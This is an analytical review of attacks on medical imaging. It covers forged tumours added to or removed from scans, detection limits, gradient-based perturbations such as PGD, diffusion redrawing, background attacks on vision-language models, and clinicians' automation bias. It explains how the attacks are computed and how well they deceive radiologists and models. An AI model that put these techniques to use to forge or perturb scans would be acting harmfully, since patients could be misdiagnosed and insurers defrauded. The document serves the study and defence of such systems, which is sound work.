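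The model's answer depends only on the scan, so two groups with the same mix of scans must produce the same mix of answers. Perfect forgeries of diseased scans therefore deceive a model with 95% sensitivity 95% of the time, and one with 60% sensitivity 60% of the time. These rates include some forgeries made from healthy scans that the model would have called diseased anyway, but there are few of those if its specificity is high. For attacks that hide disease, the success rate equals the model's specificity, because the model clears a perfect forgery of a healthy scan as often as it clears a healthy patient.

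If a hospital wants to use a diagnostic model as a safeguard, buying a more sensitive one helps patients with real tumours but also makes the check more likely to confirm a forged tumour.

The rates at which forgeries deceive radiologists and the model also set a minimum on how often a forgery that deceives one deceives the other. Suppose forgeries deceive radiologists 70% of the time, which is close to radiologists' sensitivity for lung nodules on CT, and deceive the model 95% of the time. These rates add up to 165%, so at least 65% of forgeries must deceive both. That is at least 93% of the forgeries that deceive the radiologist (65 out of 70). For a model with 60% sensitivity, which forgeries would deceive 60% of the time, the minimum drops to 43%, although the real overlap could be much higher.

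Zhou and colleagues' results roughly fit the rule. Their model detected 59.5% of authentic cancers. Among mammograms with inserted cancer whose originals it had read correctly, it reported cancer in 65.5%. It classified 87.6% of authentic healthy mammograms as healthy, and 95.5% of those with cancer removed. Both rates are somewhat higher for the forgeries, perhaps because the generators produced unusually typical examples of cancer and of healthy tissue.

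The evidence is similar for people who have only the image. According to JUCM, a journal of urgent-care medicine, 17 radiologists diagnosed generated and real X-rays with about the same accuracy, around 92%.

Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images with and without erased lesions, so that its answer would depend on whether the lesion was visible. On the 20 erasures that specialists had accepted, it reported the finding only once. Relying more on the image is an improvement in ordinary use, because patients do not want treatment for something their scan does not show. But it also means that an attacker who erases real lesions would deceive MedScope-4B far more often than the commercial models.

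### How much a detector can learn from the image alone

A manipulation detector avoids the problem of sensitivity because it does not test for disease. The limit on its performance depends on how much forged images differ from authentic ones. The usual measure of this difference is the total variation distance, *d*. It is the largest gap, over all possible sets of images, between the share of forgeries that fall in the set and the share of authentic images that do. The distance is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution and 1 if they have no images in common.

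A detector in effect picks one such set and flags everything in it. The two shares for that set are the detector's detection rate and false-alarm rate, and the gap between them cannot be larger than the largest possible gap:

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ *d*

*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) uses the same inequality to measure how much generated data reveal about the people in the training set. If *d* is 0.1 and a hospital accepts 1% false alarms, the detector can catch at most 11% of forgeries. In a batch of 10 forged and 1,000 authentic scans, it would catch about one forgery at best and flag 10 authentic scans. This limit applies to every method that uses only the image, including visual inspection by a radiologist.

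*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derives a matching limit on the AUROC for text, and the mathematics is the same for images:

AUROC ≤ ½ + *d* − *d*²/2

With *d* at 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.595, only a little better than guessing. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a *d* of about 0.55. In the paper's experiments, *d* also shrank as language models improved. If the same happens as image generators improve, detection from the image alone will get harder.

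Nobody knows *d* for forged medical scans in general, but a good detector shows it cannot be small. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the most accurate of five breast radiologists flagged 71% of forged mammograms and 6% of authentic ones, so *d* was at least about 0.65 for those images. Yet the diagnostic model reported cancer in the forgeries at close to its usual rate. To deceive a diagnostic model, a forgery only has to match authentic scans in the features the model uses, but a manipulation detector can use all the others.

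*Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) rejects the conclusion that detection is impossible. It assumes that real and generated images always differ by at least some positive amount, which would mean that a detector can always do better than chance. That is correct, but a small difference gives only a small advantage. With a *d* of 0.1, the detector still misses 89% of forgeries at a 1% false-alarm rate.

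There is more hope in testing many images together. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that the distance grows when a detector judges *n* independent samples from one source as a group. It becomes at least:

1 − 2*e*^(−*nd*²/2)

If a clinic sends an insurer 600 forged images, each with a *d* of 0.1, the distance for the whole batch is at least 0.90. The insurer could count how many images show some feature that is 10 percentage points more common in forgeries. This test could catch at least 95% of clinics that forge everything while wrongly flagging at most 5% of honest ones. The insurer would have to know which feature to count, and a clinic that forged only a few images would be harder to catch.

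Pooling therefore suits cases like the Florida dermatologist's, with thousands of claims from one doctor, but it does not help when someone has altered a single scan of a politician. The hundreds of slices in a CT scan do not count as separate samples, because *d* already compares whole scans.

### Four attacks compared

In one simple attack, someone replaces a patient's scan with another patient's. The image is authentic, so the radiologist and the model can both read it correctly and still be wrong about the patient. If the attacker picks at random from diseased patients, *d* is zero and a manipulation detector can do no better than chance. An attacker who picks an obvious cancer will deceive the diagnostic model even more often than its sensitivity suggests. Comparing the scan with the patient's earlier ones is more likely to expose the swap.

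A swapped image might not deceive some models because they barely use the image, but such models would be of little use as a diagnostic check. Gurram and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which researchers replaced chest X-rays with ones showing the opposite diagnosis, and several AI systems kept many of the answers that had been correct before the swap. In the same study, a language model that received only the questions scored 55.3%, better than two systems that also received the images.

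Invisible noise in a scan at first deceives only the model, because the radiologist sees no change. Zhou and colleagues expect experts to catch such attacks easily, since the model's answer doesn't match what the image plainly shows, but whether they do depends on how much they trust the model.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists written breast-imaging cases with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage trainees recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right, but only 45.3% when it was wrong. For advanced trainees, the rate barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. The cases were invented and contained no images, so the experiment did not test how well trainees would notice that an estimate didn't match a real scan. But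 the results suggest how noise that no human can see could still mislead a junior doctor, by causing the machine to give a wrong estimate.

A false computer mark can deceive the clinician directly. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) showed three radiologists chest X-rays with boxes that supposedly came from an AI tool. On 12 X-rays without a lesion, the researchers had drawn boxes around harmless structures such as overlapping ribs. The radiologists read the same X-rays without boxes at least two weeks later.

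| | Correct without the box | Correct with the box | Deceived by the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Radiologist 2 | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 5 of 7 |
| Radiologist 3 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

The second radiologist was also by far the fastest, taking a median of 5.2 seconds on X-rays where the box correctly marked a lesion, compared with 14.6 and 13.2 seconds for the other two. Working quickly may have made this radiologist rely more on the boxes, but three people are too few to tell.

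A diagnostic model that receives the X-ray without the box is unaffected, so the box deceives only the clinician. If the box is saved in the image file, it may affect the model too. Makino and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier, approved for use in Europe, that had learned to associate surgeons' ink marks with melanoma. Its false-positive rate rose by 40% when other researchers tested it.

Deception is hard to establish when a lesion is borderline. If radiologists disagree about the original scan, a reader who changes their mind after an alteration may have done so by chance. Showing each version to many readers is more informative. If 6 of 10 report cancer on the original and 9 of 10 on the altered version, the alteration probably had an effect, though groups this small would not prove it.

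Finlayson and colleagues expected attackers to prefer borderline cases, but a case that is borderline for people may be clear to the model. In *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, Lewis, Wells and colleagues (2026) gave the same 30 mammogram cases to 35 readers and an AI model. Most readers were wrong on six cases and the model on seven, but only one case was in both groups. The model gave a score of 0.087, well below its threshold of 0.2, to one cancer that 62.9% of readers recognised.

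An attacker who chooses cases that doctors find doubtful may therefore have to make a large change to move the model's score across its threshold, while one who chooses cases near the threshold risks picking some that a doctor finds obvious. The safest targets are cases that doctors find doubtful and that also score near the model's threshold. This small test had at most one such case, so they may be rare.

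## Forged scans that deceive both radiologists and diagnostic models

Researchers can directly test the claim that forged scans deceive both clinicians and diagnostic models by giving both the same forged images and asking for a diagnosis. Mirsky and colleagues did this with lung scans in 2019. Two other large studies, of mammograms in 2021 and X-rays in 2026, each tested only half of the claim.

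### Lung tumours added and removed

Mirsky and colleagues gave 80 complete CT scans to three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, and to a model that had won the 2017 Data Science Bowl, a million-dollar competition to diagnose lung cancer. The radiologists did not know the experiment's purpose or that anyone had altered the scans. The forgery software had added one to four tumours, averaging 14.4 millimetres across, to each of 30 scans. It had removed every nodule from each of another 30, including at least one of 10 to 16 millimetres. The other 20 scans were authentic, and half of them showed cancer.

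| Scans and answer | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 with tumours added: cancer reported | 29 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 with tumours removed: no cancer reported | 28 | 27 | 26 | 26 |
| 10 authentic with cancer: cancer reported | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 authentic without cancer: no cancer reported | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Of the 30 scans with added tumours, 29 deceived all four readers (three radiologists and the model), which is about as strong as evidence of joint deception can be from 30 scans. Removing tumours deceived the readers slightly less often, but their totals still imply that the model and any one radiologist were both wrong on at least 22 of the 30 scans, and that all four readers were wrong on at least 17.

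The paper's text overstates how often the removals succeeded. It describes the model as completely fooled and gives an average success rate of 95.8%, but the counts in the table average 89% across the four readers. The difference matters to a hospital that hopes a model will catch a tumour someone has hidden, because on these figures it would catch a few.

The forged tumours would also have changed patients' care. The radiologists agreed that about a third of the tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy and that all of them needed follow-up. The most experienced radiologist rated the tumours as more dangerous than the other radiologists did.

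The tumours' size probably helped the attack, because a radiologist who accepted the scan as real was almost certain to report a 14-millimetre tumour. It probably also helped that the test scans came from the same public collection as the generator's training scans. Forged scans from an unfamiliar hospital's scanner might be less convincing.

### Two studies that each test half the claim

In the mammogram study by Zhou and colleagues, 251 of 363 forged images (69%) changed the diagnostic model's answer from right to wrong: 42 of 44 removals and 209 of 319 insertions.

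The study by Zhou and colleagues is much weaker evidence about radiologists than about diagnostic models, because the five radiologists who took part judged only whether each image was real, fake or uncertain, and made no diagnoses. They recognised between 29% and 71% of the fakes. A radiologist who accepts a forged mammogram as real may still overlook the inserted cancer, in which case the forgery deceives only the model. On the other hand, these radiologists were looking for fakes, and would probably recognise fewer in ordinary work. Zhou and colleagues leave the effect on radiologists' diagnoses to future research.

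The attack also relied on inside knowledge of the diagnostic model. Zhou and colleagues trained their generator against a discriminator that had nearly the same structure as that model and started from its learned parameters. Someone without a copy of the model could not do this, so the 69% figure comes from something close to a white-box attack.

The generator may therefore have learned the features this particular model uses. The model separated forged cancers from forged healthy images better than it separated authentic ones, with an AUROC of 0.94 against 0.82. This advantage disappeared with smaller images, where the AUROC on forgeries was 0.79, although about the same share of them deceived the model. Mirsky and colleagues did not train their generator against the model they attacked, so their results are better evidence of what an attacker without access to the target model can do.

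In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*, published in *Radiology*, Tordjman et al. (2026) had seventeen radiologists from six countries examine 264 X-rays, half of them AI-generated. One set contained 154 X-rays of different parts of the body, with fakes made by ChatGPT. The other contained 110 chest X-rays, with fakes made by RoentGen, a diffusion model from Stanford.

The radiologists first diagnosed the 154 X-rays without knowing that any were fake. JUCM reports that in this test they were about 92% accurate on both real and fake images. For a fake, an accurate diagnosis presumably means that the radiologist named the condition ChatGPT had been asked to draw. No patient had that condition, so the forgeries succeeded roughly 92% of the time.

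Four general-purpose AI models then had a different task, judging whether each X-ray was authentic. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that their accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on the ChatGPT set and from 52% to 89% on the chest X-rays, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o, which had made the ChatGPT fakes, was the best at recognising them. Because the models were tested on detecting fakes, their errors don't show that the same images would deceive a model built to diagnose disease.

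| | Lung CT (2019) | Mammograms (2021) | X-rays (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Tumours added to or removed from real scans | Cancer inserted into or removed from real images | Whole images generated |
| Clinicians judged | Disease, then authenticity | Authenticity | Disease, then authenticity |
| Models judged | Disease | Disease | Authenticity |
| Evidence of deceived diagnoses | Clinicians and model | Model only | Clinicians only |

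Only the lung study shows the same forged scans deceiving both radiologists and diagnostic models. Combining the second and third studies would not establish this, because they used different kinds of image and different generators, and a forgery that deceives one reader may not deceive another.

### How well radiologists recognise forgeries

Once they knew that some of the X-rays were fake, the radiologists in Tordjman's study classified an average of 75% of the ChatGPT set correctly, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. They averaged 70% on the chest X-rays. RSNA's press release gives 62% to 78% as the range of scores on the chest set, but the paper's abstract gives those numbers as the margin of uncertainty around the average, so individual scores may have varied more widely.

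A larger test produced similar numbers. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports on a study in which Cronshaw and Williams, of the University of Edinburgh, showed 20 generated and 10 real images to 182 radiologists. The radiologists recognised 75.0% of the fakes and wrongly classified 16.6% of the real images. They did better on X-rays (91% correct) than on CT (70%), but with only 30 images, a single convincing forgery makes a big difference to these rates. Only 24% of the radiologists identified one generated head CT as fake.

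Fakes from newer generators seem to be harder to catch. In the July 2026 study *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, four radiologists recognised 45.0% of the fakes and doubted 7.6% of the real X-rays. They caught 56.1% of the fakes generated from a written description alone, but only 34.0% of those made from a real, healthy X-ray, which keep much of the real person's anatomy and image texture.

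Crude forgeries are much easier to spot. Mirsky and colleagues pasted ready-made tumours into 10 scans without fitting them to the surrounding tissue, then mixed these with 10 authentic scans of cancer. The second radiologist recognised every fake, but also called three of the authentic scans fake. Image quality similarly affected detection in colonoscopy. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, gastroenterologists easily identified images from an older kind of GAN, which left visible flaws, but struggled with those from a diffusion model. Their overall accuracy was 61.2%.

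Years of practice make little difference to how well radiologists recognise fakes. Tordjman's radiologists had between 0 and 40 years of experience, which did not correlate with their accuracy. Cronshaw and Williams found no effect either, although radiologists who specialised in the relevant area did slightly better (80.7% against 76.9%). In the mammogram study, the radiologist with 14 years in breast imaging recognised the fewest fakes, and one with 7 years recognised the most.

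One reason may be that recognising a forgery is a different task from recognising a disease. *When expertise fails*, a 2026 study, tested dermatologists on a single generated photograph of vitiligo, which makes skin lose its colour. Experienced dermatologists recognised the disease but identified the photograph as fake less often than trainees did. Once told it was fake, leading specialists readily pointed out its biological errors, while the trainees struggled to. The specialists had the necessary knowledge but had not thought to use it. One image cannot establish that this is typical, but the result suggests that a warning might help.

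### Does a warning help?

To test whether a warning would help, Mirsky and colleagues told the radiologists about the attack after the first 80 scans and gave them 20 more, five each with added tumours, removed tumours, authentic cancer and healthy lungs. The paper's introduction reports that the radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added tumours and 87% of those with tumours removed, but a later section gives the attack's success rates as 70% and 90%.

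The two sets of error rates may differ because the higher one counts the model as a fourth reader. Three radiologists reading five scans make 15 readings, and 9 and 13 errors out of 15 are 60% and 87%. Adding a model that was wrong every time brings the totals to 14 and 18 out of 20, or 70% and 90%. The lower figures are therefore probably for radiologists alone, and they are the relevant ones here because a warning does not affect a model.

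On that reading, the warning cut the success rate of added tumours from 99% to 60%, though this drop comes from only five scans. The second radiologist had noticed a pattern that revealed several of the forgeries.

The warning hardly helped radiologists detect removed tumours. They marked only 2 of 30 removals as suspicious, but also suspected 5 of 23 places where nobody had removed anything, so they were more likely to suspect untouched tissue than a real removal. This is not very surprising, since a removal leaves what looks like ordinary lung and gives a suspicious radiologist less to inspect than an added tumour does.

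The 2026 X-ray study can't show how much the warning improved radiologists' recognition of fakes, because it did not measure how many they could pick out beforehand. RSNA reports that 41% "spontaneously identified AI-generated images" before the warning and that accuracy was 75% after it, but these figures measure different things. According to the abstract, the 41% is the share of radiologists (7 of 17) who said, when asked if they had noticed anything unusual, that the set contained generated images, whereas the 75% is the share of correct answers about individual X-rays.

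Ten of the 17 radiologists examined 77 fakes without reporting that any were present. Mirsky and colleagues had a similar result. When they questioned their radiologists after the first trial, only one mentioned anything odd, some noise where a tumour had been removed. The team suggests this was due to inattentional blindness, the tendency to miss something obvious while concentrating on another task.

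### The cost of suspicion

A radiologist who suspects more scans will catch more forgeries but will also doubt more authentic scans. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 chest X-rays, 10 of them forged. At the rates in the July 2026 study, a radiologist would catch four or five of the forgeries and doubt about 75 real X-rays. The rates might differ in a hospital, because 80% of the X-rays in that study were fake.

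In a session closer to hospital conditions, Zhou and colleagues showed their five radiologists 100 authentic mammograms without saying whether any were fake. The radiologists did not accept between 8% and 47% of them as real. In the next session, where half of the images were fake, all five accepted more of the authentic ones. The fourth radiologist's error rate on authentic images fell from 40% to 6%. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but Zhou and colleagues think that seeing fakes helped the radiologists recognise real images. Radiologists would not have that help in a hospital where forgeries are rare.

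They argue that some false alarms would be acceptable because the extra checks are a small burden. The burden depends on what the hospital does with a suspect image. Comparing the file with the scanner's copy takes little effort, but repeating a CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation and can delay treatment.

### Does training help?

After the first mixed session, Zhou and colleagues showed the radiologists 100 authentic mammograms next to their forged versions, with an image of the difference between each pair, but did not explain what to look for. The radiologists then judged a new set of 440 images.

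| Radiologist (years in breast imaging) | Fakes recognised before training | After | Authentic images not accepted as real before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 6% | 15% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 35% | 51% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 0% | 3% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 6% | 5% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 39% | 35% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training helped the four more experienced radiologists with little or no downside, but their figures support this for only one of the four. The third radiologist recognised many more fakes, with almost no increase in doubts about authentic images. The second caught 14 percentage points more of the fakes but also doubted 16 points more of the authentic images, which looks like greater suspicion rather than greater skill. The first gained almost nothing and raised more false alarms, and the fourth stayed about the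 same. The least experienced radiologist did worse, and after training doubted authentic images more often than fakes. On average, the five radiologists' recognition of fakes rose from 46% to 49%, while their doubts about authentic images rose from 17% to 22%.

Other kinds of practice may work better. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, nine cardiologists tried to recognise generated maps of blood flow in the heart. On average they did not do significantly better than guessing, but their rate of correct answers rose by about 20% on a second attempt. None of them had heard of GANs before the experiment, so they had a lot of room to improve.

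Tordjman's team has published its fake scans with quizzes for teaching, and lists signs of forgery such as overly smooth bones, overly straight spines and unusually clean fractures. These signs come from particular generators, so radiologists who learn them may detect older forgeries but miss those from a newer generator that no longer makes the same mistakes.

Comparison with a real image helped more. In the July 2026 study, the researchers showed each radiologist the fakes they had missed, each beside a real X-ray with the same disease. The radiologists picked out the fake 79% to 84% of the time, depending on the generator. They knew that one of the two was fake, so guessing would have scored 50%. Radiologists rarely have such a pair in practice, and the real X-ray was not an earlier one of the same patient.

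### Patient histories, earlier scans and newer models

None of these experiments tested how much the patient's history and earlier scans would help a radiologist. This information would probably help more in detecting removed tumours than added ones, because a tumour that disappears between scans without treatment needs an explanation, while real cancers can appear between scans. Mirsky and colleagues report that their software could also imitate a tumour's growth from one scan to the next, but they did not test this on radiologists.

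The three studies also tested clinicians and models separately. A radiologist who doubts that a mass is real may drop those doubts when a nodule detector also marks it, so joint deception could be more common than separate tests suggest. It could be less common for hidden tumours, if the model still reports the tumour and the radiologist looks again.

The diagnostic models in these studies are now old, but Gurram and colleagues more recently tested nine commercial models on images from which lesions had been erased. The models still reported the lesion in 41.1% to 61.6% of the full set of 219 images, whereas the 2019 lung model found cancer in only 13% of the scans with tumours removed. Some of the newer models' apparent resistance may come from imperfect erasures and from their tendency to report findings that are not there. Gurram and colleagues did not add lesions to healthy images, so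 their results don't show whether the newer models would confirm a forged tumour as readily as the lung model did.

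## Small changes that mislead the model while the clinician sees nothing wrong

A radiologist who reads a perturbed scan without the model's help should still reach the right diagnosis, even if the model does not. Since 2018, researchers have built perturbations that make medical models fail on every test image. Whether such an attack would harm a patient depends partly on what the clinician does with the model's answer.

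### How an attacker computes the change

Most attackers use the model's gradient to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel. The gradient shows whether the model's error would grow or shrink if a given pixel became slightly brighter.

Suppose a simple model computes the score 0.01*x*₁ − 0.01*x*₂ from the brightness of two pixels and reports disease if the score is above 0. Pixels with brightness 100 and 150 score −0.5, so the model reports a healthy patient. If no pixel may change by more than 2 levels, an attacker can raise the score most by changing the first to 102 and the second to 148. The score is then −0.46, so the diagnosis stays the same.

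An attacker can change all 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. If each pixel has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, moving every pixel 2 levels in the direction that raises the score adds 2 × 0.01 × 50,176, or about 1,004. That would reverse the diagnosis even for an image that had scored −500. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 4.5. A model can therefore classify images correctly despite ordinary noise and still fail when an attacker computes noise that is no stronger.

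Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Finlayson and colleagues note that researchers generally blame adversarial examples on the parts of a network that behave much like one. The gradient also changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π[*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*L*(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*))]

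Here *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps, and ∇*L* is the gradient of the model's error *L*. The sign function keeps only the direction of the gradient for each pixel, and α is the step size. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to that limit.

### Three diagnostic models in 2018

Finlayson and colleagues ran 20 such steps against each of their three models and separately tested their visible patches. The table shows the share of images each model classified correctly.

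| Images | Diabetic eye disease | Collapsed lung | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Perturbed, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Perturbed, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Computed patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Computed patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

In the white-box attacks with perturbations, the models were wrong every time and, on average, 100% confident. In the black-box attacks, which used a stand-in model with the same architecture, the target models' average confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, close to its level on unaltered images. A hospital therefore could not have found these errors by looking for uncertain answers.

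A dermatologist who submits thousands of photographs can profit from the black-box attack on the skin cancer model even if the model still reads more than a third of the images correctly. Someone who wants one particular patient misdiagnosed has only one image, so they could not rely on this attack.

The patch is a single computed pattern that works on any image. To test whether any convincing picture would work as well, Finlayson and colleagues made control patches from the real images that each model most confidently placed in the desired class. These control patches had little effect on the collapsed-lung model but lowered the skin-cancer model's accuracy by 20 percentage points. Most of the computed patch's effect therefore came from its pattern, though on skin photographs some came from simply pasting in a picture.

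These are old models with no special defences. Finlayson and colleagues also relied on their own impression that people could not see the perturbations, rather than testing this on clinicians.

### X-rays redrawn by a diffusion model

In an August 2026 study, Pal and colleagues used a white-box attack that redrew chest X-rays to mislead diagnostic models. They relied on a diffusion model to keep the whole image realistic, rather than limiting how much each pixel could change.

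Pal and colleagues tested their attack on three common network architectures, trained first to recognise atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung) and then to recognise 15 chest diseases. They compared it with older attacks, including PGD and Carlini–Wagner, which looks for a very small change that misleads the model. The table shows AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Model | Unaltered | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Diffusion |
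|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | DenseNet | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Atelectasis | ResNet | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Atelectasis | EfficientNet | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 15 diseases | DenseNet | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 15 diseases | ResNet | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 15 diseases | EfficientNet | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

The diffusion attack did the most damage in every row, causing both missed diagnoses and false ones. In the paper's examples, the model classified one diseased X-ray as normal, assigned the wrong disease to another, and labeled three healthy X-rays as diseased.

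Even so, the attack must have failed on many images. In the atelectasis test, it succeeds when the model's score falls on the wrong side of 0.5. If it had succeeded on every image, every diseased X-ray would have scored below every healthy one, and the AUROC would have been 0, as in Finlayson and colleagues' white-box tests. The older attacks also seem surprisingly weak. PGD lowered the ResNet's AUROC for atelectasis by only 0.01, although Finlayson and colleagues had used PGD to lower a ResNet's AUROC to 0 on three other tasks. The diffusion attack may therefore have done better partly because of how Pal and colleagues set up the older attacks.

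Simple defences barely helped the EfficientNet trained for 15 diseases. Blurring or compressing the altered X-rays raised its AUROC from 0.44 to about 0.46. Training it on altered X-rays with their correct diagnoses raised the AUROC to 0.54 at best, compared with 0.80 on unaltered X-rays.

The redrawn X-rays scored 0.91 against their originals on a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.85 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.81 for PGD. Because the measure covers the whole image, the score can stay high even when a small but important finding fades. Pal and colleagues acknowledge this, so they also asked for a clinical reading.

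That reading, apparently by one clinician, changed on 4.1% of the redrawn images in the atelectasis test and 26.2% in the 15-disease test. In the 15-disease test, the attack succeeds when the model reports none of the diseases that the original X-ray showed. A redrawing that erased the signs of those diseases would achieve this, but the model's output would then be correct for the image it received. The images behind the 26.2% may therefore be forged evidence rather than perturbations, and could deceive the clinician too.

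Ordinary inconsistency could also explain the 26.2%, because a reading that covers 15 diseases changes if any one of the 15 answers does. If the clinician's answer for each disease stayed the same 98% of the time, independently of the others, the whole reading would still change in 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or 26%, of cases. A change of 2% per disease is smaller than the 4.1% in the atelectasis test, and a clinician who reads the same X-ray twice could easily vary that much. Repeat readings of unaltered X-rays would show how much of the 26.2% is ordinary inconsistency, but the study reports none.

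The atelectasis test is better evidence that a model can fail while the clinician's reading remains valid, because the AUROC for the 15-disease models covers both images that kept their medical content and images that may have lost it.

### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text, are also vulnerable. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, ran black-box attacks on six of these models using X-rays, scans, skin photographs and other medical images. The researchers altered only background areas, leaving the part that matters for the diagnosis intact.

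Another language model graded the attacks, giving higher scores for answers that were wrong but clinically plausible. The attack scored 0.79 on InternVL and 0.75 on QwenVL, two general-purpose models, and 0.68 on the medical model BioMedLlama-Vision. It scored lower on two models that reason before answering, with about 0.47 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.39 on the medical model MedVLM-R1. In a separate test on 100 chest X-rays, which counted any wrong classification as a success, the attack on BioMedLlama-Vision succeeded more than 90% of the time.

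These attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 levels out of 255, about three times Finlayson and colleagues' limit. With a limit of 4 levels, the score on QwenVL fell from 0.74 to 0.43. Three medical interns rated the altered images higher in quality than images from two earlier attacks, but they did not diagnose the images. A clinician would probably make the same diagnosis because the attacks leave the diseased area untouched, but the study did not test this.

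### Whether the clinician overrules the model

A clinician's correct reading of a perturbed scan is a check on the model only if it decides what happens to the patient. The clinician has to look at the image, form a view and then overrule the model. When a hospital lets a model choose which scans a radiologist sees, the radiologist may never look at the perturbed one.

The best evidence on the other two steps comes from experiments on automation bias, in which clinicians receive wrong advice about authentic images. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions, some of them wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists were accurate 81.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong, nearly as bad as inexperienced ones. But every mammogram came with a suggestion, so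 the experiment does not show how many the same radiologists would have misread without one.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme examined 60 mammogram cases without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial tool. The set included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. On these, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it, or from 10 cancers found to between 5 and 6. Eye tracking showed that their gaze also settled on these cases slightly less often, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47.

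The tool's false marks did not cause the opposite error, since the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39% on 14 cancer-free cases that the tool had marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did with it, even though the tool displayed three false marks. The tool scored those marks at only 10% to 35%, which may have reassured the readers.

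Another explanation is that the readers may have become less inclined to call women back in the second session. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, which is the pattern the researchers found. The session with AI always came second, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. If the tool was responsible, an attacker would do better to hide a cancer from the model than to make it raise a false alert.

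Having radiologists commit to a view before they saw the AI's answer did little to protect them in another mammography experiment. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on a study led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 examinations, and the researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the scale of suspicion. When the radiologists saw the altered advice first, they followed it in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%). When they saw it after their own reading, they changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

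Adding a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI cut both rates to between 17% and 18%. The radiologists used the heatmaps in the last of three sessions, so practice may explain some of the improvement. More importantly, the researchers altered the recommendation but not the mammogram, so the heatmap still came from an unaltered image. In a perturbation attack, the software would compute the heatmap from the altered image, and it might support the wrong answer.

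A recommendation that is off by one category reasonably approximates an attack on a borderline case. It is less like Finlayson and colleagues' white-box attacks, in which models were completely confident in the wrong diagnosis. If a model reports a collapsed lung with full confidence but the X-ray plainly shows two healthy lungs, far fewer than a third of radiologists might accept the diagnosis.

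Experience protects clinicians from some false alerts. In the 2025 study *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. When the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, also finds that more experienced professionals relied less on AI, but cautions that they may ignore good advice too.

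Doctors can be quite willing to dismiss an AI alert in routine screening. DOTmed reports on a trial of about 55,000 women at a Stockholm hospital, in which an AI tool acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists. When only the AI flagged a mammogram, doctors called the woman back 4.6% of the time, compared with 14.2% when only one radiologist had flagged it. If an attack had made this tool report cancer in a healthy woman, doctors would usually not have called her back. The figures do not cover the more worrying case, in which an attack makes the AI miss a cancer and the radiologists become less vigilant.

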